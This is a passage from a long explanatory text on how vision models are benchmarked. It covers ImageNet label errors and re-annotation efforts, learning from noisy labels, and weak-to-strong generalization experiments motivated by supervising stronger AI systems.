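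Models have improved a great deal since then, but several tests from 2026 show what they still get wrong. The most recent with detailed results, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (October 2026), tests intuitive visual reasoning with pictures and video. Across its 522 tasks, 24 models failed 8,573 first attempts, a failure rate of 68% if each model tried every task once. This rate pools strong and weak models, so the best ones presumably did better.

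The researchers sorted the failures by cause. In tasks with still images, 66% were errors of perception, in which the model misread something that the scene plainly showed. The main kinds were:

| Error | Share |
|---|---|
| Misreading which way something faces | 18% |
| Misidentifying an object or person | 18% |
| Misjudging size, or whether something fits | 16% |
| Treating things that overlap in the picture as lined up in space | 15% |

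Three of the four concern direction, size and position, which captions seldom mention. On the 503 tasks that at least five models got wrong, typically 80% of the failing models made the same kind of error, so a vote among several models would not remove these errors. The pattern is consistent with developers training their models on similar text from the web, though similar designs could also produce it.

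The other tests of 2026 are less detailed but point the same way:

- *KidVis* (2026), from January, uses ten kinds of task that a young child can do. Larger models were not steadily better at them. Models also reported details that were biologically correct but not in the picture, as if they had answered from general knowledge about the animal.
- *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), from February, uses optical illusions and pictures with something wrong in them. The best commercial models matched people on some parts and fell well short overall. Several open models scored lower than a baseline that answered without seeing the picture.
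- *HumanSightBench* (2026), from November, covers seven kinds of task, chosen because people find them easy and not because models find them hard. It still found consistent weaknesses.

The selection rule in the last of these matters because current models will do badly on a test built from questions they get wrong, whatever their general ability. Choosing questions by how easily people answer them avoids that bias.

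These tests are weaker evidence about captions than the direct comparison of image networks. *HumanSightBench* points out that scores on such tests mix perception with language, prior knowledge and reasoning, and that a model can sometimes answer from the question alone. A wrong answer about a dog's direction could mean that the image network lost the information, or that the language model received it but did not use it.

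Developers have started to combine the two kinds of training. According to *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025), SigLIP 2 added self-supervised tasks to SigLIP's matching of images and captions, but still trailed DINOv3 by a wide margin at outlining objects and estimating distances. Siméoni's team worked in the opposite order. After DINOv3 had learned from photographs alone, they froze it, added two small trainable layers, and trained a text network to match captions to its features.

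## 2020 to 2026: correcting ImageNet's labels

Researchers usually judged models by their accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, whether the models had learned from labels, captions or images alone. By 2020 the best models' predictions differed from the original labels on little more than one photograph in ten, and it was unclear how many of those differences were model errors. Several teams re-examined the photographs to find out.

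### A leading question

ImageNet's workers had voted on one category at a time, without knowing the others. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Dimitris Tsipras's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology repeated the vote on 10,000 validation photographs. Each photograph had about 14 proposed labels, consisting of the original and the top five guesses of ten models, with repeats counted once. Workers still judged each label on its own, and for nearly 40% of the photographs they accepted another label at least as often as ImageNet's.

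The team then showed other workers the most popular labels side by side, and asked them to pick one for each object and say which object was the main one. These workers chose far fewer labels, so much of the confusion had come from how the question was asked. Their label for the main object matched ImageNet's on only about 80% of the photographs, although ImageNet's label was among the options. They found objects from two or more categories in 2,156 photographs, and in 650 of these the majority chose a main object that didn't match the label. ImageNet's labels had often come from the search that found the photograph, and the original vote had done little to correct them.

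*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) re-annotated the whole validation set. Six models proposed labels, about seven per photograph. Where all six agreed with the original label, the team kept it without human review, which left 24,889 photographs to check. Five raters saw each of these with up to eight candidate labels at once and answered yes, no or maybe to each. For animals, the team counted the original label as a sixth vote, since it often came from a specialist website. One photograph labeled "passenger car" showed a school bus, and one labeled "quill" showed a feather boa. The team dropped 3,163 photographs for which raters accepted no label.

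The original labels were 90.0% accurate when scored against the new ones. Two models, Noisy Student and BiT-L, scored 90.5%, so they matched the raters' judgments slightly better than the original labels did. BiT-L had an advantage because it was one of the six models that proposed labels, so its first guess was always among the proposals. Noisy Student did just as well without that advantage.

### Letting software find the mistakes

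Northcutt and colleagues used software to search ten popular test sets for wrong labels. Their method, confident learning, first works out how confident a model usually is about each category. Suppose it gives "white wolf" an average probability of 0.7 on photographs with that label, and "Samoyed" an average of 0.6 on photographs labelled "Samoyed". It then meets a photograph labelled "white wolf" and gives "Samoyed" 0.75 and "white wolf" 0.2. Only "Samoyed" beats its usual level, so the program flags the label as suspect. (The numbers are invented.)

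People then checked the flagged examples and confirmed errors in an average of 3.3% of the labels across the ten test sets. This is a minimum, because nobody checked the examples that the program didn't flag. The program is especially likely to miss systematic errors. If most Samoyeds were labelled as white wolves, a model trained on those labels would learn the mistake and flag the few correct labels.

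Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed by hand every remaining mistake of a few top models, which already scored above 97% when any valid label counted as correct. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were not mistakes, but 40% were obviously wrong to the reviewers. The team collected 68 of the obvious mistakes into a test on which a good model should be nearly perfect, though the models of the time fell far short.

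### ReImageNet

In August 2026 Volkov and colleagues at the Czech Technical University in Prague published ReImageNet, a new set of labels for all 50,000 validation photographs. They trained seven annotators in-house, aged 16 to 50, who were not experts on most of the subjects. Each annotator worked through groups of related categories, such as snakes.

Before labelling, annotators studied the photographs in each category and wrote a working definition, because the category names often described the photographs poorly. "Tiger cat" contained striped tabby cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. "Ear, spike, capitulum" means a spike of grain, but most of the pictures show corn. The team preferred renaming such categories to throwing out their photographs. Annotators then drew a box around each object and named it, with on-screen suggestions from two models.

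The team had expected to settle the rules in advance, since it had already catalogued many of ImageNet's flaws. But annotators kept asking about cases the rules didn't cover, such as whether a toy gun is a gun or whether a television seen in a mirror counts. The team added tags for imitations and reflections. At first, annotators had to label every visible object, and they ended up zooming in on distant people to label T-shirts and socks a few dozen pixels wide. The result depended on how hard each person looked, so the team changed the rule to objects that stand out on first viewing. Annotators have since been rechecking the earlier photographs against the final rules, and the team expects only minor changes.

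Its published counts divide the photographs as follows:

| What annotators found | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One listed object, and the original label was right | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several listed objects, including the one in the label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One listed object, and the original label was wrong | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several listed objects, none of them the one in the label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
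| No object from any of the 1,000 categories | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows add up to the 12% of labels that were wrong. The second and fourth rows add up to the 33.3% of photographs with several valid labels, a figure that depends heavily on the labelling rules. Beyer's team had found several labels on 14.9% of photographs, Shankar's on 18.3% and Tsipras's on 21.6%. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to starting by labelling everything.

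### 0.3% or 12%

In 2009, ImageNet's makers reported that 99.7% of their labels were right. In 2014, Russakovsky and colleagues found five errors in 1,500 test photographs, or 0.3%. If the Prague team's 12% error rate applied to those photographs, there should have been about 180 errors, a difference too large to be due to chance.

The difference comes from how the checkers judged the labels. In the earlier checks, people started from the label and judged whether it fitted. One validation photograph of a snake has the label "Saharan horned viper", and most people would accept it. The Prague annotators knew that the list also contains the sidewinder, a North American snake that looks nearly the same. They traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label. In 2026, a label could also fail because it named something too small to notice or because the team had redefined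 the category.

So the 99.7% shows that voting kept out pictures plainly of something else, while the 12% is closer to how often another category would have fitted better. The 12% is also uncertain. *Hard or Mislabeled?* compared Beyer's labels with the Prague team's and found that they agreed on only 86% of photographs about whether the original label was right. The original label was wrong for 15.7% of photographs by Beyer's labels and 11.1% by the Prague team's, after leaving out photographs the annotators were unsure about.

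### What correction does to the rankings

The table shows accuracy on the photographs that contain at least one listed object. The last column covers the 2,763 photographs with a single listed object and a wrong original label, and scores each model by the corrected label:

| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels | Where the original label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 (fine-tuned on ImageNet labels) | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |
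| EfficientNetV2 (trained on ImageNet labels) | 87.1% | 88.2% | 36.7% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version (captions) | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (multimodal language model) | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL (multimodal language model) | 71.0% | 77.0% | 45.7% |

GPT-5.4 gained 5.1 points and EVA-02 gained 0.05. The top and bottom of the ranking did not change, but SigLIP 2 overtook EfficientNetV2. In the last column the order is roughly reversed, with the language models about three points ahead of SigLIP 2 and about ten ahead of the two models trained on ImageNet labels.

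Part of the language models' remaining deficit comes from how the test turns their answers into categories. GPT-5.4 described each photograph in its own words, and a program picked the category name closest in meaning. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested an older model, GPT-4o, both this way and by giving it the full list of 1,000 categories to choose from. On corrected labels, it scored 77.6% when the program picked the category and 82.4% when it chose from the list. The 4.8-point difference is about as large as GPT-5.4's gain from correcting the labels.

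### Did models learn the labelling process?

EVA-02 may have gained so little because some of its score had come from predicting how ImageNet's labels were made. Beyer and colleagues had already tested this idea in 2020 by comparing models with an imagined viewer who recognises every listed object in a photograph and names one at random. A photograph labelled "desktop computer" usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so this viewer would match the label 29.9% of the time. The best models matched it 71.1% of the time.

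That doesn't settle the matter, because a model could legitimately beat chance by naming the most prominent object. But Tsipras's team found that models still matched the label far more often than chance in photographs where people thought the main object was something else. Many photographs labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, mainly show a military uniform. A model can learn that uniforms often appear under "pickelhaube", though a person asked what is in the photograph would say "uniform".

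Figures from Kisel and colleagues allow a more direct test. They re-annotated 625 categories, leaving out most wild animals, and reported how often each model was right by the original labels and how often it was right by both sets. For EVA-02 these shares are 90.13% and 84.37%. The difference of 5.76%, or about 1,800 of the 31,250 photographs, consists of cases in which the model gave the original label and annotators had found no such object. Annotators had rejected the original label in favour of another on 2,972 photographs, so EVA-02 reproduced about 61% of the rejected labels. The same subtraction for other models gives:

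| Model | Gave the rejected label | Gave a corrected label |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 61% | 28% |
| EfficientNet-L2 (trained on ImageNet labels) | 58% | 29% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 48% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL | 30% | 39% |

EVA-02 had not trained on these photographs, but its training photographs came from the same kind of searches and votes. It gave the rejected label twice as often as a right one. Confusion between similar things probably explains some of these answers, but probably not all of them, because the language models, which are weaker at this test overall, made the same mistakes much less often.

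The effect is real but limited. EVA-02 led GPT-4o by 13.7 points on the original labels and still led by 7.7 on the corrected ones. Some of what EVA-02 learned is also a kind of knowledge, since a network that labels tabbies "tiger cat" has learned how ImageNet uses the name, but this knowledge is of no use outside ImageNet.

### Errors in harder test sets

As scores on ImageNet approached their ceiling, researchers built harder tests, often by keeping the photographs that existing models got wrong. But a model can also be marked wrong because the photograph's label is wrong. To measure this effect, *Hard or Mislabeled?* ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's validation set. For 1,892 photographs, none of the classifiers' answers matched the label. Of those photographs with a clear annotation, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% overall.

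The share of wrong labels in such a selection is

θ = π × c ÷ f

Here π is the initial share of wrong labels, f is the share of photographs that survive the selection, and c is the share of wrongly labelled photographs that survive. With π at 11.1%, f at 3.8% and θ at 61%, c is about 21%. Only about 1.7% of the correctly labelled photographs survived, so a wrong label made a photograph about twelve times as likely to enter the "hard" set. Only 11% of the survivors showed one correctly labelled object that no model could name, which is what a test-builder would want.

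ImageNet-Hard, one of the published tests built this way, takes about half its pictures from ImageNet. Of those that could be checked, 32% had no correct label among the accepted answers. Scoring the best model strictly by the corrected labels raised its accuracy only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because it gained credit for right answers but lost credit for matching wrong labels. No model in the top ten moved more than two places. By one person's count, about 10% of ImageNet-A's labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet. This may be partly because people picked out clear photographs of single objects for it after the models had failed on them.

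Volkov and colleagues estimated errors in other derived test sets by using two models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, whose mistakes tend to differ. On ImageNet, when the two agreed on an answer, the corrected labels contradicted them 4.74% of the time. On ImageNetV2, the rebuilt test set, the original labels contradicted them 11.15% of the time, over 6,801 photographs. If the models are equally reliable on both sets, the excess must be label errors:

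(0.1115 − 0.0474) × 6,801 ≈ 436 photographs

Across six such sets, the rate of disagreement was 1.7 to 5.8 times the rate on ImageNet. The team calls these counts lower bounds, but that assumes equal reliability, which is doubtful for sets of sketches or odd camera angles, where both models could make the same mistakes.

Object detection datasets mostly have a different problem, which is unlabelled objects. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated four such datasets and found 40% more objects in COCO's validation photographs and 60% more in KITTI, a set of street scenes. Detectors mostly kept their rankings, except on KITTI. There, RT-DETR, which was fine-tuned for the dataset, fell from 78.5 points to 27.3, while Grounding DINO, a general detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned which cars KITTI's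 annotators tended to skip. Some of the change on KITTI comes from different labelling rules, because the new annotators also labelled regions that KITTI's makers had marked to be ignored.

### Models that help write the answers

Kisel and colleagues also used GPT-4o to check their annotators' work. They had annotators look again at photographs where its answer differed from the new labels, without showing which answer came from whom. In about half of the disputed cases with a single label, the annotators either replaced their label with GPT-4o's answer or added it to theirs, so the check exposed many mistakes by careful, trained people. In the other half they kept their own labels, so accepting the model's answers automatically would have introduced many errors.

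However, annotators reconsidered only the photographs on which GPT-4o disagreed with them, so any mistakes it shared with them went uncorrected. Each round of checking can therefore only move the labels towards the model's answers. Volkov and colleagues also use suggestions from multimodal models in their second pass, and such models are among those that gain most from the corrected labels. The gains are similar for models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Google, so one company's suggestions are unlikely to explain them, but models trained on similar data may share mistakes. The Prague team warns that when a model writes a test's answers, the test may measure agreement with that model.

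Suggested labels also influence human annotators. Penquitt's team showed some workers a proposed category for each object and asked others to name the object without one. For kitchen objects in COCO, workers chose the proposed category 16.8 percentage points more often when they could see it. The team found no such effect for KITTI's driving scenes, perhaps because a car is harder to mistake for something else.

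Using models to clean a test can also inflate the scores of similar models. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, flagged a label when two leading ImageNet models both confidently disagreed with it. Human reviewers, who were allowed to consult ChatGPT or Gemini, upheld about two-thirds of the flags that only this method had raised. A combination of two other leading models scored 96.3% on the cleaned photographs, up from 90.1% before cleaning. The researchers took this as a sign that ImageNet is nearly saturated. But removing photographs where two strong models disagree with the label will raise the scores of other strong models whether the labels were wrong or the photographs were just difficult.

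Models can't yet reliably audit labels either. *Hard or Mislabeled?* used two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to check labels, and counted a label as wrong only if both flagged it. This method caught 47% of the wrong labels in a random sample of ImageNet photographs, but only about 7% of the errors that a human annotator had found in ImageNet-A.

Automation of labeling has gone furthest for object outlines. *Segment Anything* (Kirillov, Mintun and colleagues at Meta, 2023) describes a collection of 1.1 billion outlines on 11 million photographs. A model drew 99.1% of the outlines without human help. At first annotators drew outlines with the model's help, and the team repeatedly retrained the model on the results. Next the model outlined the objects it was confident about and people added the rest. In the last stage the model worked alone. Professional annotators then corrected about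 50,000 of its outlines, and in 94% of cases the corrected version overlapped the original by more than 90%.

Outlines suit this treatment because anyone can see whether one follows the edge of an object, and these outlines have no category names to get wrong. The check was still limited, because annotators started from the model's outline, which may have influenced them, and correcting outlines doesn't reveal objects that the model missed.

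### Categories of people

The audits of ImageNet's test labels assume that a photograph has a right answer, even if only a wildlife biologist can supply it. But the full ImageNet also has categories of people, and for many of these a photograph can't show whether someone belongs. *Excavating AI* (2019), by the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen, drew attention to categories such as "kleptomaniac", "hypocrite" and "failure", which ImageNet had taken from WordNet along with its other categories. A photograph of a young man drinking beer had the label "alcoholic". Crawford and Paglen's website *ImageNet Roulette* let visitors upload a picture of themselves and see how a network trained on these categories labelled them.

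Crawford and Paglen objected partly that the labels were insulting, and partly that they described things that aren't visible. The voting procedure made the second problem worse. Workers who were asked whether a picture showed a hypocrite could agree only by relying on a shared stereotype, and a large majority would then have counted as evidence that the label was right.

ImageNet's makers had been reviewing these categories themselves. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, examined all 2,832 categories of people. They judged 1,593 unsafe, either because the word itself was offensive, such as a slur, or because applying it to a stranger could be offensive, as with categories for religion or sexual orientation. The team decided to remove these along with about 600,000 pictures. It then had workers rate, from 1 to 5, how easily each of the remaining 1,239 called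 up an image, as "basketball player" does and "philanthropist" does not. Only 158 reached 4, the level the team required.

Filtering left far fewer categories, but it was the right correction, because even a better annotator can't fix a label that can't be judged from the photograph. Filtering barely affected the yearly challenge, whose 1,000 categories include only three kinds of people: scuba diver, groom and baseball player.

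## 2023 to 2026: models that outperform their labellers

When both were scored against Beyer's re-annotation of ImageNet's validation photographs, the network Noisy Student was slightly more accurate than ImageNet's own labels, although it had learned from labels of the same kind. Whether a model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from depends less on how many of them are wrong than on how the errors are distributed.

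### A teacher who is usually wrong

Suppose a task has K categories, and a teacher gives a wrong label with probability ε, picking evenly from the other K − 1 categories. The true label then has a share of 1 − ε, and each wrong label has a share of ε ÷ (K − 1). Training moves a model's probabilities towards those shares, so with enough examples its first guess is right as long as

1 − ε > ε ÷ (K − 1), which is the same as ε < (K − 1) ÷ K

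With ten categories, the teacher can be wrong almost 90% of the time. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the limit is 99.9%.

Real mistakes aren't spread evenly, and then the true label has to be more common than the most common wrong one. Here are three invented teachers labelling photographs of Samoyeds in a task with ten categories:

| Labels the teacher gives | Teacher's accuracy | Student's first guess |
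|---|---|---|
| "Samoyed" 20%, each of the nine others 8.9% | 20% | Samoyed |
| "Samoyed" 45%, "white wolf" 40%, the rest 15% | 45% | Samoyed |
| "Samoyed" 40%, "white wolf" 60% | 40% | white wolf |

A student model that learns its teacher's most common label for Samoyeds can classify them all correctly even if the teacher is right only 20% of the time, as long as the teacher gives each wrong label less often than that. If the teacher is right 40% of the time but gives the same wrong label the other 60%, the student will misclassify them all.

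In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues tested how far this holds in practice by adding random labels to a fixed set of correct ones. On MNIST's handwritten digits, they added 100 random labels for each correct one. The true digit then had 10.9% of the labels and each wrong digit had 9.9%, yet a small convolutional network reached 91% accuracy. On ImageNet, with five random labels for each correct one, an 18-layer residual network reached 70% top-5 accuracy.

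They also tested 20 false labels for each correct one, with the false labels skewed towards particular digits. The skew made little difference until the most common false label was about as frequent as the true one, as expected from the arithmetic.

The network needs many more labels when they are noisy. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with fifty. The total number of labels rose from 22,000 to 510,000.

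Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, suggest an approximate exchange rate between noisy and correct labels, based on how much information a label carries about the truth. For evenly spread errors this is

bits per label = log₂ K + (1 − ε) log₂ (1 − ε) + ε log₂ (ε ÷ (K − 1))

For the ten digits, a correct label carries 3.32 bits of information. A label from a teacher who is wrong half the time carries 0.74 bits, and one from a teacher who is wrong 80% of the time carries 0.064, so 50,000 labels from the second teacher contain about as much information as 960 correct ones. Guan and colleagues trained a small network on 50,000 digits and found a test error of 1.01% with correct labels, 2.29% with half of them wrong and 8.23% with 80% wrong. They concluded that a teacher's accuracy does not limit the student's if the teacher's errors are random.

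That condition is hard to meet outside an experiment. In both studies the wrong labels depended at most on the true category and never on the individual picture, but people often mislabel a photograph because something in it misleads them. In the grades for diabetic eye disease that mainly interested Guan's team, two doctors agreed 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who later regraded a photograph repeated the original grade 70.7% of the time. So some errors must be passing lapses, which training can average out, but some of the disagreement between doctors probably comes from lasting differences in how they grade.

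To deal with differences between doctors, Guan and colleagues trained one network to predict each of 31 doctors' opinions separately, then learned how much weight to give each prediction. This matched specialists' consensus grades better than training on the doctors' average opinion did. The method can correct for one unreliable doctor, but not for a mistake that all 31 make.

### Noisy Student

A teacher can also be a network. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019), Xie, Luong and colleagues started with a network trained on ImageNet's labels, which had a top-1 accuracy of 85.0%. They used it to label pictures from Google's JFT collection, ignoring JFT's existing labels. After dropping pictures that a small network could not place in any ImageNet category with reasonable confidence, they had 81 million different images. They then trained a larger network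 on these and ImageNet's labelled photographs, and used that network as the teacher for the next round. After three rounds, top-1 accuracy was 88.4%.

The larger network accounts for 0.5 points of the gain, since it reached 85.5% when trained on ImageNet's labels alone. The other 2.9 points came from the method. When the teacher and student were the same size and the team ran only one round, the gain was about 0.8 points.

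Xie and colleagues credit noise for the student network's ability to learn from its teacher's guesses. The teacher labelled each picture in its original form, but the student had to reproduce the label from a distorted copy while dropout disabled some of its neurons. If the teacher recognised a whippet in a clear photograph, the student had to recognise it in a skewed or discoloured one. The largest gains came on pictures that were harder than ImageNet's or unlike them. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier models had got wrong, the method raised the same network's accuracy from 49.6% to 83.7%.

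Noisy Student is only a partial example of a student beating its teacher, because the student also trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million human labels.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Developers train language models partly on human judgements of which answers are better, and this works only while people can tell. Nobody could reliably judge a million lines of complicated code, for example. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), from an OpenAI group that included AlexNet's co-author Ilya Sutskever, therefore examines whether a weak supervisor can bring out the abilities of a much stronger model. The group could not yet test this with people supervising a superhuman model, so it had a small model supervise a stronger one instead.

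The experiment needs three trained models. The team trains the weak supervisor on correct answers and uses it to label new examples. It trains the strong student on those labels. It also trains a second copy of the strong model on the correct answers, to find the ceiling, or how well the student could have done with a perfect teacher. The main result is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

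A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the supervisor's mistakes did no harm.

Nearly all the students beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero for the weakest supervisors. On predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to the team's concern, it was usually about 10%.

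The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which can't happen if a student copies only the correct labels. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors.

The team's best remedy on language tasks was to reward the student for trusting its own answers. The new training target is a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's current answer, rounded to yes or no. Suppose that the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student leans towards "yes". If the student's own answer has a weight of 0.75, the target is

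0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825

Training now pushes the student towards "yes", although its supervisor leaned towards "no". With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made results slightly worse when the two models were close in size.

### AlexNet as the teacher

In one of the experiments, AlexNet was the supervisor and labelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which it had not trained on. The students were linear probes on two frozen DINO networks, which had learned from images alone. One was a ResNet-50, and the other was ViT-B/8, a larger network that processes a picture as a sequence of small patches. The team trained each probe on 40,000 of the photographs with AlexNet's labels and tested it on the other 10,000 with ImageNet's labels.

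| Student | AlexNet | Student trained on AlexNet's labels | Student trained on ImageNet's labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

For the larger student, the last column is

(64.2 − 56.6) ÷ (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 ÷ 18.3 ≈ 41.5%

At AlexNet's error rate, about 17,400 of the 40,000 training labels were wrong, yet the student correctly classified 7.6% more of the test photographs than AlexNet did. The most likely reason is that DINO had already placed similar photographs close together. If AlexNet labelled most whippets "whippet" and a few "Italian greyhound", "sofa" or "pillow", a simple classifier on DINO's features would tend to give the whole group the most common label.

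The student still fell 10.7 points short of its ceiling. Each category had about 40 training photographs, and AlexNet had labelled about 23 of them correctly on average. If its mistakes had been spread evenly over the other 999 categories, hardly any wrong label would have appeared twice among a category's photographs, and the student should have come much closer to the ceiling. So AlexNet's mistakes must have followed patterns that the student could learn, though a probe trained on so few photographs may also have memorised some individual errors.

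The larger student gained more points but recovered a smaller share of the gap. Liu and Alahi (2024) found a related pattern in their paper *Co-Supervised Learning*. They weakened AlexNet to different degrees by varying the number of steps for which they retrained its last layer, then used each version to teach the same DINO network. The further the supervisor was below the student's ceiling, the smaller the share of the gap the student recovered. This is discouraging if people are to supervise systems much more capable than themselves.

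### Why disagreement can help

Burns and colleagues noticed that students gained more when they disagreed more with their supervisors. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this for tasks where the answer is a number. If each term is an average squared difference, then

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

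Suppose a supervisor estimates a dog's weight from two photographs as 26 kg and 18 kg. The dog weighs 20 kg, so the supervisor's mean squared error is (6² + 2²) ÷ 2 = 20. Suppose also that the student's features are identical for both photographs, because it learned during pretraining to ignore the camera angle. The student has to give one answer for both, and 22 kg best fits the supervisor's labels.

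The mean squared disagreement between the student and the supervisor is (4² + 4²) ÷ 2 = 16. The student's mean squared error is 2² = 4, which equals the supervisor's error of 20 minus that disagreement. The student could not copy the part of the supervisor's error that depended on the camera angle, but it did copy the average overestimate of 2 kg, since nothing in its features prevented that.

The theorem assumes that the student's features can express the right answer. If they can't, disagreeing with the supervisor may make the student less accurate than the supervisor. If the photographs had shown two different dogs that weighed 26 kg and 18 kg, the supervisor would have been perfect, and a student that could not tell the dogs apart would have been wrong about both. The proof also requires a student that adjusts only a simple final layer, or something mathematically similar, and finds the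 best fit to the labels. Charikar and colleagues show that the result nearly holds when the student's features are nearly good enough and the number of labels is limited.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification. This version requires a less common way of training the student, which averages many small classifiers and measures disagreement in the opposite direction from the usual loss.

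The number of labels matters too. More labels always help when each error is independent. But a trained network gives the same answer every time it sees the same picture, so its errors form a fixed pattern, which a student with enough examples and capacity can learn exactly. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that, in simple linear models, a student with no more capacity than its teacher can still beat it, but in many cases only with a moderate number of teacher-labelled examples. With too few, the student learns too little, and with too many, it learns the teacher's errors. The paper cites a 2025 study of language models that found the same decline at large numbers of examples. Other explanations for the student's advantage include better features, stopping training early and stronger penalties on large weights, all of which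 also keep the student from copying its teacher too closely.

### Choosing teachers and checking their labels

In most of these experiments, the supervisor labels data like the data it was trained on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) study supervisors that label unfamiliar data, which they compare to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. They repeated the ImageNet experiment with photographs that software had blurred, fogged or otherwise damaged in 19 ways. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19.

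The team used several supervisors and learned how much weight to give each one. The student first trains on pictures on which all the supervisors agree, and then the supervisors' weights and the student are adjusted together. The team tested this on pictures from new wildlife cameras, new hospitals and later satellite surveys, and reports a 55% improvement on image classification over the best rival method. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without being told which one that was. The method depends on the supervisors making different mistakes, since a mistake they all share would count as agreement.

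Liu and Alahi also used several supervisors, each a specialist in some of the categories. For each photograph, they chose the specialist whose answer was closest to the student's current one and discarded labels that looked unreliable. This improved on a single supervisor by more than 15%.

The most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one to learn from. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) describes two cases, and in both the supervisors have an average squared error of 5. In the first, the student's error is 3 because its features filter out most of the supervisors' mistakes. In the second, the student can reproduce the mistakes, and its error is 6, higher than the supervisors'. In the dog example, a supervisor whose estimates swing with the camera angle might be better than a steadier one who always guesses 3 kg too high.

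Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data alone, in any amount, cannot always determine which supervisor to prefer. They construct two situations that look identical without correct labels, but the best weights for two supervisors are 5/8 and 3/8 in one and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other. The number of correct labels needed to tell such situations apart depends on how many supervisors there are and how much is still unknown about them, not on the size of the student. The proofs cover students that learn in a simple linear way, so they may not apply to a network that changes its features during training.

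With some correct labels, developers can also filter a supervisor's answers. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from a weak language model's internal activity whether its answer was right. They then trained the student only on the answers that scored highest. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions:

| | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
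|---|---|---|
| Teacher (a much smaller model from the same family) | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student before this training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Trained on randomly chosen answers from the teacher | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Trained on the filtered answers | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Trained on correct answers | 81.2% | 87.0% |

After filtering, the teacher's answers were almost as useful for training as correct ones. For the Qwen teacher, 98% of the answers that passed the filter were right. The students were already far ahead of their teachers before training, so the meaningful test was whether they could match students trained on correct labels. The filter learned from correct labels on a similar set of questions, and it worked worse when the task format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. The team did not test it on images.

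A shared mistake is the hardest kind to filter out. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. Take two models that are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results would coincide on 82%. If the results actually coincide on 94%, the overlap score is

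(0.94 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.67

Goel and colleagues measured how similar two models' mistakes are, taking into account which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is. They trained stronger language models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, and found that the stronger models gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the weaker model's. They also found that leading language models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. If that continues, models will become worse at correcting each other, including when developers use them to propose or check the labels in a test set.

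### Are small models a fair substitute for people?

Burns and colleagues doubt that their experiment closely resembles human supervision, and they give two main reasons.

One difference is that people may be easier to imitate than small models. A future language model will have read an enormous amount of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. If people train it on their own judgements, the easiest thing for it to learn may be to predict those judgements, mistakes included. The strong models in the experiments had no such practice at predicting a smaller model's errors.

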